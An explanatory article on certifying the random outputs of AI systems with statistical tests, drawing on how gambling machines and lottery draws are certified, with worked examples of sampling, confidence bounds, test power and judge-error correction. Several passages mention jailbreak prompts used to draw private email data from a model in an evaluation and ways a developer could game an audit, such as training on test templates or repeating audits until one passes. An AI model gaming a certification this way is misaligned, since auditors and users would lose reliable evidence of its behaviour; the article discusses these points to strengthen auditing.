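# Certifying the output distributions of stochastic AI systems through statistical testing

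## What is being certified when a system's outputs are random

Certifying the output distribution of an AI system means drawing many samples to check whether the system produces its possible outputs with acceptable probabilities. This is necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question can get different answers, one of which may be false or harmful. An auditor therefore learns very little from one good answer. The auditor can instead certify a claim about frequency, for example that a model refuses a certain kind of request at least 99 times in 100.

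The *output distribution* gives the probability that a system produces each possible output for a given input and settings. A *specification* is a written statement of what that distribution must satisfy, precise enough to test. A *certificate* states that a named version of a system met its specification, and gives the test, the sample size and the confidence level.

### How a language model draws an answer

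A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model takes in all the text so far (its instructions, the user's question, the part of the answer already written) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through the arithmetic. The scores can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

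p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund, and the next token can only be "Yes", "No" or "Please" (as in "Please send the order number"). Scores of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08 at temperature 1 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects "Yes", one from 0.5 up to 0.8 selects "No", and one of 0.8 or above selects "Please". The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

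With these probabilities, two customers who send the same message get the same first word only 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). The replies tend to diverge further after a different first word, since one that opens with "No" will probably continue as a refusal. In an agent, a system that uses a model's output to take actions, the actions can differ too. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent in which a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human.

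The operator can reshape the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature concentrates them on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads them out. Top-p, the other common setting, cuts off the unlikely tail. The software keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. As *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out, the size of that set grows or shrinks with the shape of the distribution, which a fixed cut-off at the best ten or fifty tokens would not allow. In the refund example the settings do this:

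| Setting | "Yes" | "No" | "Please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. Yet if a specification required the assistant to open with "No" at most a quarter of the time, the system would meet it at temperature 0.5 and violate it at temperature 1. A certificate therefore has to include the settings to identify which output distribution was certified.

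Setting the temperature to zero, which in most software means always taking the highest-scoring token, removes the deliberate random draw but does not guarantee identical answers. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server usually processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can shift the scores by tiny amounts. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer follows the new token.

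Developers can no longer adjust the sampling settings of several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a level GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that set either parameter to a non-default value, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.1. An outside auditor must therefore test these models at the vendor's settings. Under the same condition as for temperature and top-p, OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was, so the auditor has to estimate those probabilities from samples.

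An auditor cares about whole answers, so even a full readout would not settle much. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens, almost none of which will ever appear in an audit. In practice, an auditor has to sort answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and estimate the probability of each class. That requires a *judge*, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output has the property being counted. Once a judge has labeled each answer yes or no, the auditor can treat the model's outputs statistically much like coin flips.

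### What a statistical test can show

A coin's owner claims that it is fair, meaning that heads comes up with probability 0.5. This claim is the *null hypothesis*, the claim under test. Before flipping the coin 100 times, an auditor decides that it will fail if it shows 39 or fewer heads, or 61 or more. A fair coin will fail about 3.5 percent of the time by chance. This is the *false alarm rate*, the probability that a test fails a system that meets its specification. Statisticians write it as alpha and commonly keep it at or below 5 percent.

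Suppose the coin lands heads 58 times. The *p-value* is the probability that a fair coin would give a number of heads at least this far from 50 in either direction, which is about 0.13. The result is inside the limits, so the coin passes.

Passing a test does not prove that the null hypothesis is true. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time could easily give 58 heads in 100 tosses, and is more likely to do so than a fair coin. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis, and that the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. The American Statistical Association took the same position in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which states that a large p-value "does not imply evidence in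 favor of the null hypothesis".

How strongly a pass counts as evidence against a deviation depends on the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a deviation of that size. The 60-percent coin fails the 100-flip test about 46 percent of the time, so it is more likely to pass than not. A 55-percent coin fails only about 14 percent of the time. With 1,000 flips, the auditor can fail any coin that lands heads 468 times or fewer, or 532 times or more, and still keep the false alarm rate under 5 percent. The 55-percent coin then fails about 88 percent of the time, and the 60-percent coin almost always.

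With enough flips, a test will also reject a coin whose bias is too small to matter. In a million flips, a coin that lands heads 50.2 percent of the time fails a test of fairness at the 5 percent level about 98 times in 100. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that any effect, however small, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which deviations matter, since no statistical test can determine this.

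A *confidence bound* is a more informative way to report the same flips. It is a limit computed from samples by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated audits. A lower and an upper bound together make a confidence interval. For 58 heads in 100, the 95 percent interval runs from about 48 to about 68 percent. This range shows that the coin may be fair or badly bent, which the word "passed" conceals.

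Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval describes how often such intervals contain the true value over many uses, if all the assumptions behind them hold. Any one interval either contains the true value or does not. People with statistical training often get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. In one Dutch survey, only about 2 percent of respondents recognised that six common statements about a confidence interval were all false. Still, intervals seem to be misread less than significance tests. Among Australian students, 39 percent read a non-significant test result as "no effect", compared with 13 percent when they saw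 an interval. This is a fair argument for printing the bound as well as the verdict on certificates, which people without statistical training will read.

Lytsy and colleagues describe how Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in a single case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule of behaviour, fixed in advance, that would control the frequency of errors over many uses. Certification is much closer to Neyman and Pearson's approach. A laboratory that tests thousands of devices can say how often its rule will fail a good device, but not whether a particular device that failed is good.

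All of these figures depend on assumptions that are easy to break. Greenland and colleagues argue that a p-value tests the entire set of assumptions, including how the analyst gathered the data and chose what to report. The coin calculation assumes that no flip influences another. A hundred answers from one long conversation would violate that assumption because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Selecting among results also breaks the assumptions. An auditor who runs twenty independent tests at a 5 percent false alarm rate on a flawless system has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and a developer can get a pass by repeating an audit until it comes out well. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed, and a certificate should meet the same standard.

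### Three questions an auditor may ask

Auditors can replace the untestable question "Is the system all right?" with at least three narrower ones, and a good answer to one does not imply a good answer to the others.

A certifier can test whether a system's outputs follow a stated distribution, as one would test whether a coin is fair. Gambling regulators apply this kind of test to random number generators, the devices or programs that supply the random values used to choose a game's outcomes. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario requires these values to be independent, equally likely and unpredictable. Their statistics must fall within a 99 percent confidence interval on tests for uneven counts, unusual streaks and dependence between successive values. Such tests seldom apply directly to language models, because nobody has specified how probable each reply should be. They do apply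 when someone asks a model to roll a die or pick a name at random from a list.

Most safety claims about AI are claims that the rate of a bad output is below a limit. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), who present *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such claims, give the example that a response to a prompt drawn from a distribution of "harm-eliciting" prompts is safe with probability at least 0.99. To check this claim, an auditor draws prompts independently from that *prompt distribution*, the defined population of inputs, has a judge count the safe responses, and computes a confidence interval for the true rate. A cautious regulator can require evidence of safety by passing the system only when the upper 95 percent bound on the bad rate lies below the limit. A system whose true rate is at or above the limit then passes at most about 5 percent of the time, and too small a sample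 leads to a refusal. A lower bound can also show that a system is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues report with 95 percent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under the adversarial prompts they specified.

*Is this the same system that was tested before?* A certificate covers a named version, but users reach a model through a server they cannot inspect. Hydari and Iqbal note that a provider can update the model or change the system that runs it, and that differences in numerical precision or in how the server routes requests can also alter the token probabilities. The auditor therefore compares samples from the served model with samples from a trusted copy, called the *reference model*. Both sets of samples are noisy, and the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so, as with the coin, finding no difference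 means only that any difference was too small for the test to detect reliably. Staying under a limit on harmful replies would not prove that the models are the same either, because a cheaper substitute could produce harmful replies just as rarely as the original and still give worse medical advice.

### Why compare AI systems with slot machines

Regulators have long had to certify slot machines and lottery draws, whose outputs are random by design. No single spin can show that a slot machine is honest. The player cannot see inside it, and the operator may stand to gain if it pays out less than it should. Someone who relies on a company's language model is in much the same position. Gambling regulators responded with published technical rules and laboratory testing. Some people rigged machines or draws anyway, and records of those cases show which checks caught them. Language models differ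 from games of chance in three main ways. No one has set the odds of a model's replies, there are too many possible replies to list, and each reply depends on the conversation before it, whereas a game has known odds, a manageable list of outcomes, and draws that are supposed to be independent of one another.

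## How gambling machines and lottery draws are certified

Gambling regulators rely heavily on independent laboratories to test games before the public can bet on them, and some laboratories also write the standards. Gaming Laboratories International, a private company that has tested gambling equipment since 1989, publishes *GLI-19* (2020), a widely applicable standard for online gambling. Any regulator can adopt the company's standards in whole or in part. The Maine Gambling Control Unit, for example, adopted three of them as its technical requirements for electronic bingo. In July 2026 the company released a draft of the next version, *GLI-19* (2026), for public comment. The draft's rules for statistical testing are almost unchanged.

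A supplier gives the laboratory its documentation, access to its source code and a test environment equivalent to the one players will use. If the product has many optional settings, the laboratory may not be able to test them all, so it has to know which ones the operator will choose.

### Reading the code and rebuilding the program

The laboratory begins by reviewing the source code. Its reviewers follow every step critical to the random outcome, compare the algorithms with published versions, and look for bias, mistakes, malicious code and undisclosed switches. For casino machines in Ontario, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission's *Gaming Device Control Programs* similarly requires reviewers to trace the code from the call to the random number generator through to the game's outcome, and to confirm that no other routine can change the result. Ontario defines an independent reviewer fairly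 loosely, since the supplier can authorise its own staff to certify the review if they were not directly involved in developing the device.

Bias often enters through scaling, the step that converts the generator's raw numbers into the range a game needs. Suppose a generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255 with equal probability, and a game needs a digit from 0 to 9. A programmer might divide each number by ten and keep the remainder. Each digit from 0 to 5 then comes from 26 of the raw numbers and has a probability of 10.16 percent, while each digit from 6 to 9 comes from only 25 and has a probability of 9.77 percent. The usual remedy is to discard any raw number of 250 or more and draw again, which GLI-19 allows.

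A reviewer can calculate this bias exactly from a line of code. Under the federal rule for electronic bingo and similar games on tribal land (reproduced by FindLaw), scaling counts as unbiased if the measured bias is no greater than 1 in 50 million. A generator with about 4.3 billion possible raw values would meet that limit even with the remainder method, because the digits' probabilities would differ by only 1 in 4.3 billion.

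Checking the source code does little good if the machine runs a different program. A tool compiles source code into the program that the machine runs, and people cannot easily read the compiled version. The 2026 draft therefore requires that the laboratory receive the means to compile the code itself, and that the result be identical to the program the supplier submitted. The 2020 version has no such requirement in its section on laboratory testing, and Gaming Laboratories International's *Executive Summary of Changes for GLI-19 V4.0* (2026) lists compilation checks among the additions. Eddie Tipton, an insider who rigged several American lottery draws, used an altered program file.

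Comparing files carries over to AI much better than reading code does. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and an auditor with access to them can check that two copies are identical. But the auditor can't read the weights to find out how often the model will refuse a request, because that rate isn't written anywhere among the billions of numbers.

### What the randomness tests look for

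The laboratory runs its statistical tests on the "final outcome output", meaning the values left after all scaling, shuffling and mapping, because one of these steps can favour some digits even if the generator is flawless. An AI auditor should likewise test the answer that reaches the user, after any filtering or rewriting, since those steps change the output distribution.

Under Gaming Laboratories International's standard, the laboratory chooses tests to suit the device. The standard lists seven: chi-square, runs, serial correlation, interplay correlation, coupon collector's, overlaps and duplicates. A laboratory would want more than one because a faulty generator can pass a single test. For example, a generator that should draw the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, but instead counts from 0 to 9 over and over, would pass a chi-square test of digit frequencies even though its output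 is predictable.

The chi-square test compares how often each digit came up with how often it should have:

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i

Here O_i is the observed count of digit i and E_i is the expected count. With 10,000 draws, each expected count is 1,000, so a digit that came up 1,060 times would add 3.6 to the total. For a sound generator with ten digits, the total averages 9 and exceeds 21.67 about once in 100 samples. *Software requirements for randomness testing* (South Dakota Administrative Rules, 1989) leaves the division by the expected count out of its definition, and these limits would not apply without it. The counting generator passes with a chi-square of zero because it produces every digit exactly 1,000 times and the test ignores the order of the draws.

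A runs test looks for patterns in that order. The tester can label each digit low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) and count the runs, which are unbroken stretches of one label. A sound generator that gives 50 lows and 50 highs will produce about 51 runs, and usually between 41 and 61. The counting generator fails with only 20 runs because it repeats five lows followed by five highs. A generator that strictly alternated between low and high would also fail, because its 100 runs would be too many.

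The serial correlation test checks whether one draw helps to predict the next. In 10,000 independent draws, the correlation between successive digits should lie within about 0.026 of zero 99 times in 100. For the counting generator it is about 0.45. Slot machine rules in Indiana and South Dakota apply this test to the same reel in successive games, and a separate correlation test to each pair of reels within a game. Both tests can miss dependence if the laboratory uses ordinary correlation, which measures only how well a straight line fits the data and can be zero even when two draws depend strongly on each other.

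The coupon collector's test is named after the problem of completing a set of coupons when each packet contains one at random. The tester repeatedly counts how many draws it takes for all ten digits to appear, then compares these counts with their theoretical distribution. A sound generator needs 29.3 draws on average and takes the minimum of ten only about once in 2,800 attempts, whereas the counting generator takes ten every time. The test can also expose a generator that produces a digit too rarely for long stretches and too often later, even if the overall counts look normal.

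Each of these tests looks for a type of pattern chosen in advance. The federal rule names several more, including a gap test for the spacing between repeats of the same value and a poker test for the combinations within small groups of draws. A generator could pass all of them and still be unsuitable for gambling, because a person who knew its algorithm and internal state could compute every future draw. Regulators therefore have separate rules on seeding and cryptographic strength. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires software generators in devices approved from January 2027 to be cryptographically secure and to pass a recognised battery of randomness tests, such as Diehard or NIST SP 800-22. The board's chair put the revised standards into effect on 13 March 2026 (Dreitzer, 2026, *Adoption of Technical Standard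 1*).

### What "99 percent confidence" means

Under GLI-19, the laboratory evaluates its tests "collectively, at a 99% confidence level", so a sound device will fail the full set of tests about once in 100 evaluations. The confidence level is not the probability that a passing device is fair, and it does not determine the tests' power to detect an unfair one.

Suppose one digit comes up 11 percent of the time and the other nine share the remainder equally, at about 9.89 percent each. This is a serious fault. In a game that returned ten times the stake for guessing the digit, a player who knew about it would make an average profit of 10 percent. In 10,000 draws, the favoured digit should appear about 1,100 times and each of the others about 989 times, where a fair generator would average 1,000. With these averages in place of the observed counts, the chi-square formula gives:

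100² / 1,000 + 9 × (11.1² / 1,000) ≈ 11.1

The bias raises the average chi-square from 9 to about 20.1, an increase statisticians call the noncentrality. The device fails only if chi-square exceeds 21.67, so an average sample from the biased generator would pass. The test detects the bias about 38 percent of the time, and that would rise to about 90 percent with 24,000 draws.

A software generator can produce 24,000 draws with very little computation. Gaming Laboratories International requires enough data to detect significant deviations "with high frequency", but doesn't specify how large a deviation or how high a frequency. A certificate should therefore also give the smallest bias that the test would probably have detected.

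The standard sets a minimum of 10,000 outcomes for mechanical devices, such as roulette wheels, card shufflers and the blowers that mix lottery balls. A lottery with two draws a week would take 96 years to produce that many, so the laboratory has to run the machine specially for the test. It must run the machine much as it will run in the field, and replace balls or cards as often as the supplier recommends. A regulator can accept fewer outcomes where 10,000 would be impractical, but the laboratory must then explain the statistical limitations in its report. Approval covers only the parts tested, so a shuffler approved for plastic cards is not approved for paper ones.

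The only practical way to enforce the federal limit on scaling bias, 1 in 50 million, is to examine the algorithm. If one digit's probability were off by that much, a laboratory would need about 2.5 quadrillion draws to have even a 38 percent chance of detecting it.

Running several tests raises the false alarm rate. With seven independent tests at 99 percent confidence each, a sound device would fail at least one 6.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^7). The simplest way to bring the total back to 1 percent is to allow each test a false alarm rate of 0.01/7, or about 0.0014. This Bonferroni correction keeps the total at or below 1 percent even when the tests overlap in what they measure. GLI-19 specifies the confidence level for the tests as a whole and leaves the method to the laboratory.

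For the ten-digit generator, the correction raises the chi-square limit from 21.67 to 26.94, which lowers the chance of detecting the 11-percent digit in 10,000 draws from 38 to 18 percent. A laboratory that adds tests to its list should therefore also collect more data.

Other regulators set their levels differently. The Indiana Gaming Commission's *Randomness events; randomness testing* requires at least 99 percent for each test separately, and South Dakota requires at least 98 percent. Nevada applies a 95 percent limit to the chi-square test. The federal rule sets a 99 percent level but does not specify whether it applies to each test or to all of them together. Ontario's rules for casino machines require only "applicable statistical tests" and give no level, although the regulator uses a 99 percent interval elsewhere. The table applies four of these rules to the chi-square test in the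 ten-digit example, with 10,000 draws.

| Rule | Chi-square limit | Sound generator fails | 11-percent digit detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 95 percent | 16.92 | 5 percent | 62 percent |
| South Dakota, 98 percent per test | 19.68 | 2 percent | 48 percent |
| Indiana, 99 percent per test | 21.67 | 1 percent | 38 percent |
| GLI-19, 99 percent over seven tests, divided equally | 26.94 | 0.14 percent | 18 percent |

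For the same number of draws, a higher confidence level makes the test easier to pass, even though it sounds stricter. Nevada's 95 percent limit is the most likely of the four to reject a machine, whether or not the machine is biased.

Setting a significance level for each test separately can produce many false alarms. On a slot machine with three reels, South Dakota's four tests could yield twelve results, since each test would give one result per reel or per pair of reels. If those results were independent, a sound machine would fail at least one about 22 percent of the time. Neither South Dakota's rule nor Indiana's covers what a laboratory should do after a failure, including whether it may keep drawing fresh samples until the machine passes.

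These differences can affect approvals in other jurisdictions. AGCO's *Casino Electronic Gaming Devices and Gaming Systems Minimum Technical Standards* (2019) allows the Ontario regulator to approve a machine after limited review if a jurisdiction with similar standards has already approved it. But standards that look similar could give a biased machine quite different chances of passing. AI regulators who wanted to accept one another's certificates would have to compare sample sizes and statistical power as well as confidence levels.

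### Re-testing after changes

Under the 2026 draft of GLI-19, a regulator's change management programme determines which changes to a tested component need further testing. The amount of testing depends on the nature, extent and potential impact of the change. The laboratory may also have to test again when an operator connects an approved component to the rest of its system.

Nevada has more detailed rules. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer can modify an approved gaming device, and it needs written permission first. In an emergency, if a change is needed to prevent cheating or a malfunction, the chair of the Gaming Control Board can give permission orally, and the manufacturer must apply in writing within 15 days. For an ordinary change, the manufacturer submits an independent laboratory's results. The board can also ask for up to two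 working models, which it may dismantle. It can decide that the altered device is different enough to need approval as a new device.

The board may then allow or require a trial in a casino, normally for up to 180 days. During the trial, the manufacturer cannot make further changes without written approval, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play the device. Either could influence the results by playing, just as an AI developer could by sending its own traffic to a model on trial.

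In Nevada, a modification includes any change to the control programs, which determine whether a bet wins or loses. It generally also includes a change to the theoretical hold, the share of stakes that the game is designed to keep. Swapping in another approved part does not count, and neither does a change to graphics or sound, unless players need them to understand the game. A similar line is hard to draw for a language model, because even a small change to the wording of its instructions could alter how often it refuses a request or gives a wrong answer. An AI regulator would have to either treat every edit to the instructions as a modification or find a quick way to test which ones matter.

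### Calculating what a game pays back

Return to player (RTP) is the share of stakes that a game pays back over the long run. A game with a theoretical hold of 10 percent has an RTP of 90 percent. A laboratory can determine RTP much more accurately by arithmetic than by playing the game many times.

Consider a game that costs 1 credit to play. It pays 10 credits with probability 0.05, 100 credits with probability 0.004, and otherwise nothing. The RTP is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability:

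0.05 × 10 + 0.004 × 100 = 0.90

The result is exactly 90 percent if the probabilities are right. To find out how well a simulation would do, the laboratory needs the standard deviation of a single play, which measures how widely payouts vary around their average. People in the industry refer to this spread as the game's volatility. The variance is the average squared payout minus the square of the average payout:

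0.05 × 10² + 0.004 × 100² − 0.90² = 44.19

The standard deviation is the square root of 44.19, or about 6.65 credits. An average over 10,000 plays has a standard error of 6.65/√10,000, or 0.0665, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13 percentage points, in each direction. A simulation of that length could easily put this game's return at 80 percent of stakes, or above 100 percent. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1.7 million plays.

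Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100-credit prize. A game that paid 1.8 credits half the time and nothing otherwise would also have an RTP of 90 percent, but its standard deviation would be only 0.9, and 10,000 plays would be enough to estimate its RTP to within 1.8 points. After approval, some regulators require a comparison of a game's actual payments with its theoretical RTP. Anyone who makes this comparison has to account for volatility, or they will suspect games that are working correctly.

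Very rare prizes make simulation even less reliable. Gaming Laboratories International allows games to advertise a top award without showing players the odds, even if they are as long as 1 in 100 million. If such a prize paid 5 million times the stake, it would account for 5 percentage points of the RTP. A simulation of 10 million plays would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and would then underestimate the RTP by 5 points.

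A calculation weights the rare prize by its probability. For a simple machine with three reels of 20 positions each, the laboratory can list all 8,000 combinations and add up what they pay. In games where players bet against the house, the standard requires every betting option to have a theoretical payout of at least 75 percent, unless the regulator sets another figure. If skill affects the result, the laboratory assumes the best possible play. If a growing jackpot counts toward the theoretical payout, the laboratory uses the lowest available jackpot settings.

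The calculation assumes that the symbols appear with the intended probabilities and that the program pays the prizes in the table. The randomness tests and the code review check these assumptions. Simulation is still a useful cross-check. If several million plays of the 100-credit game gave an RTP five points away from the calculated value, the laboratory would know that either the program or the arithmetic was wrong.

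A language model has no equivalent of the prize table, so its auditor has to rely on samples and faces the same problem of volatility. If most of a model's errors were trivial but a few were disastrous, an estimate of average harm based on 10,000 answers could be as far off as a simulated estimate of a jackpot game's payout.

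## Stating what an AI system's outputs should be

A language model doesn't come with a list of possible outputs and their intended probabilities, so its auditor must first specify what the outputs should be. A workable specification names one property, such as promising a refund that the shop does not owe, and limits how often it may occur.

### The parts of a specification

Two people who read the same output should be able to agree on whether it has the property. "Gives poor service" would not meet this requirement, while "promises a refund that the written policy does not allow" probably would.

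The auditor also has to decide what the judge looks at. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026), a mathematical account of when one part of an AI coding system can safely replace another, gives the example of two programs that sort a list. Both return the same sorted list, but one overwrites the original. A tester who checks only the returned list will treat them as equivalent. Similarly, a judge who reads only a shop assistant's replies will miss a refund that the assistant issued through a payment tool without mentioning it.

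The choice of what to count also matters. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) certifies how reliably a model reads inputs of about 43,700 events each. An input passes only if the model reads every event correctly. Errors within an input may depend on one another, so counting whole inputs preserves the independence that the statistics need. The paper gives the input length with every bound, and its authors fixed the random seeds before the run.

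The *prompt distribution* defines which inputs the claim covers. The limit on the failure rate is a judgement about harm, and converting the rate into numbers of people helps in making it. An AI shop assistant that handles a million conversations a month can fail 1,000 customers a month and still meet a limit of 0.1 percent. The confidence level determines how often the test may pass a system that exceeds the limit.

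Finally, Priami advises auditors to freeze or record the model version, the context (including the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings and the tools. Output length also belongs on this list, because a 100-token reply has fewer chances to go wrong than a 2,000-token one. If the provider changes the model during an audit or reuses stored answers, Priami recommends analysing the periods separately or using a statistical method that allows for dependence.

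### How Lumos describes a distribution of prompts

To specify a distribution of test prompts rather than a fixed list, an auditor needs a procedure for generating new prompts. In Lumos, the specification language from December 2025, that procedure starts from a graph. Each node holds a piece of text, and each edge joins two pieces that belong together.

One specification by Chaudhary and colleagues uses a program that generates questions from a medical graph of drugs and diseases. The program picks a drug at random, then a disease that the drug treats, then a disease for which the drug is dangerous. It puts the two diseases into a template that asks which drug treats the first and is unsafe with the second. The graph also supplies the correct answer. Whoever writes the program can give some nodes more weight than others to control how often each kind of question comes up.

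The same method can produce conversations. In another specification, the nodes are harmful questions, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program follows the edges to select three different questions and asks the model each in turn, keeping the earlier answers in the model's context. Each conversation is one observation and counts as safe only if all three answers are safe.

Lumos starts every run from the same program state with fresh random numbers so that the observations are independent. Any outside tool, including the judge, must keep no memory between runs and must not change during the audit. A language model can therefore serve as judge if each case gets a new session and the vendor doesn't update the model during the audit.

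Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small open models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A driving simulator produced 200 scenes for each specification. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
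| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop here? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the vehicle stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL's errors in the rain were refusals of turns it could have made, because the right answer to the question about turning was always yes. A model that answered yes every time would have scored 100 percent. The paper presents Qwen2-VL's sharp drop in accuracy as a critical safety risk, but Llava's errors about stopping look more dangerous, since in one scene it reported a clear road when a barrier was straight ahead. The specifications measure accuracy, so a missed barrier counts the same as a needless stop. Both models always output their highest-scoring token, so the intervals reflect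 random variation in the scenes but not in the answers.

The finding that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24 percent chance of leaking private email addresses needs to be interpreted with similar care. It comes from ten specifications, each combining one passage from a collection of Enron emails with 50 random sets of jailbreak instructions, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. A program called Beaver computed bounds on the probability of a leak across all the answers the model could give. That probability was at least 79 percent for three of the passages, but Beaver could not rule out zero for the other seven. The 24 percent is the average of the ten lower bounds, and it was the same without the jailbreak instructions.

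When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt at the model's default settings, the interval for safe answers was 94 to 99 percent. They attribute the gap to those settings, but this explanation does not fit the three bad passages well. Beaver found almost no possible safe answers to them, so the two checks may have counted different things as leaks. A specification that fixed the settings and defined a leak would have prevented this confusion.

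### The choice of prompt distribution

The main objection to a certificate of this kind is that it holds only for the prompts its author chose to draw from. In the driving results, Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in 83 percent of clear scenes and 6 percent of rainy ones. Its overall score would be about 75 percent if a tenth of the scenes had rain, and about 45 percent if half did. Laboratories that test gambling machines hardly face this problem, because a player cannot change a reel's odds by phrasing a request differently.

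Defenders can reply that an auditor can publish the distribution and let others argue over it. Anyone with weather records can dispute a stated share of rainy scenes, which they couldn't do if the auditor only made a vague claim of "extensive testing". Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, illustrate how such an argument might go. They studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Their program randomly drew the scenario (from 34 types), the language (English or Mandarin), whether the customer had signed in, and the number of customer messages. They disclose that the program drew too many complicated orders and cancellations, and that they expect the agent's automated checks to do somewhat better on real traffic.

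The reply is strongest when the auditor reports results for each group of prompts separately, because readers can then apply their own weights to the groups. A system that meets the limit in every group also meets it for any mixture of those groups.

Publishing the prompt generator does not help with prompts outside the groups, and it lets a developer train the model on the test's templates. The auditor can keep the sampled prompts secret until the developer has submitted the system, but the developer can still use the generator to produce similar ones. A second, private set of prompts written by other people would show whether the model had learned only the templates, but outsiders could not check that part of the audit.

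Attackers do not draw prompts at random. If an attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A specification for deliberate misuse should therefore measure success over a whole campaign of attempts rather than for each attempt. Publishing the prompt distribution is a good response to the charge that the auditor chose it arbitrarily, but it does not extend the certificate to inputs that the auditor never drew.

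### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss outputs that have the property and flag outputs that do not. Its *sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the property that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of outputs without the property that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine the rate that an auditor observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

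Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge other models' answers.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a system's outputs are harmful, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless outputs, which adds 999 false flags. About nine in ten of the 1,094 flagged outputs are therefore harmless, and the observed rate of 1.094 percent is eleven times the true one. The formula recovers the right answer:

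(0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001

This happens whenever the property is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows, for predictions of violence, that if 1 percent of cases are positive, a tool must flag positive cases at no less than 99 times the rate of negative ones for at least half of its flags to be right. If 0.1 percent are positive, the required ratio is 999, and the judge in the example has a ratio of 95. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a real case involving tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. When 2 percent of references are invented, the best tools find one invented reference for every six to ten flags.

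The correction works in theory because the example assumes that the auditor knows the judge's exact specificity. If the auditor uses 99 percent but the real specificity is 98.9 percent, the formula returns about 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate. If the real specificity is 99.1 percent, the formula returns a rate slightly below zero. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label about 38,000 harmless outputs.

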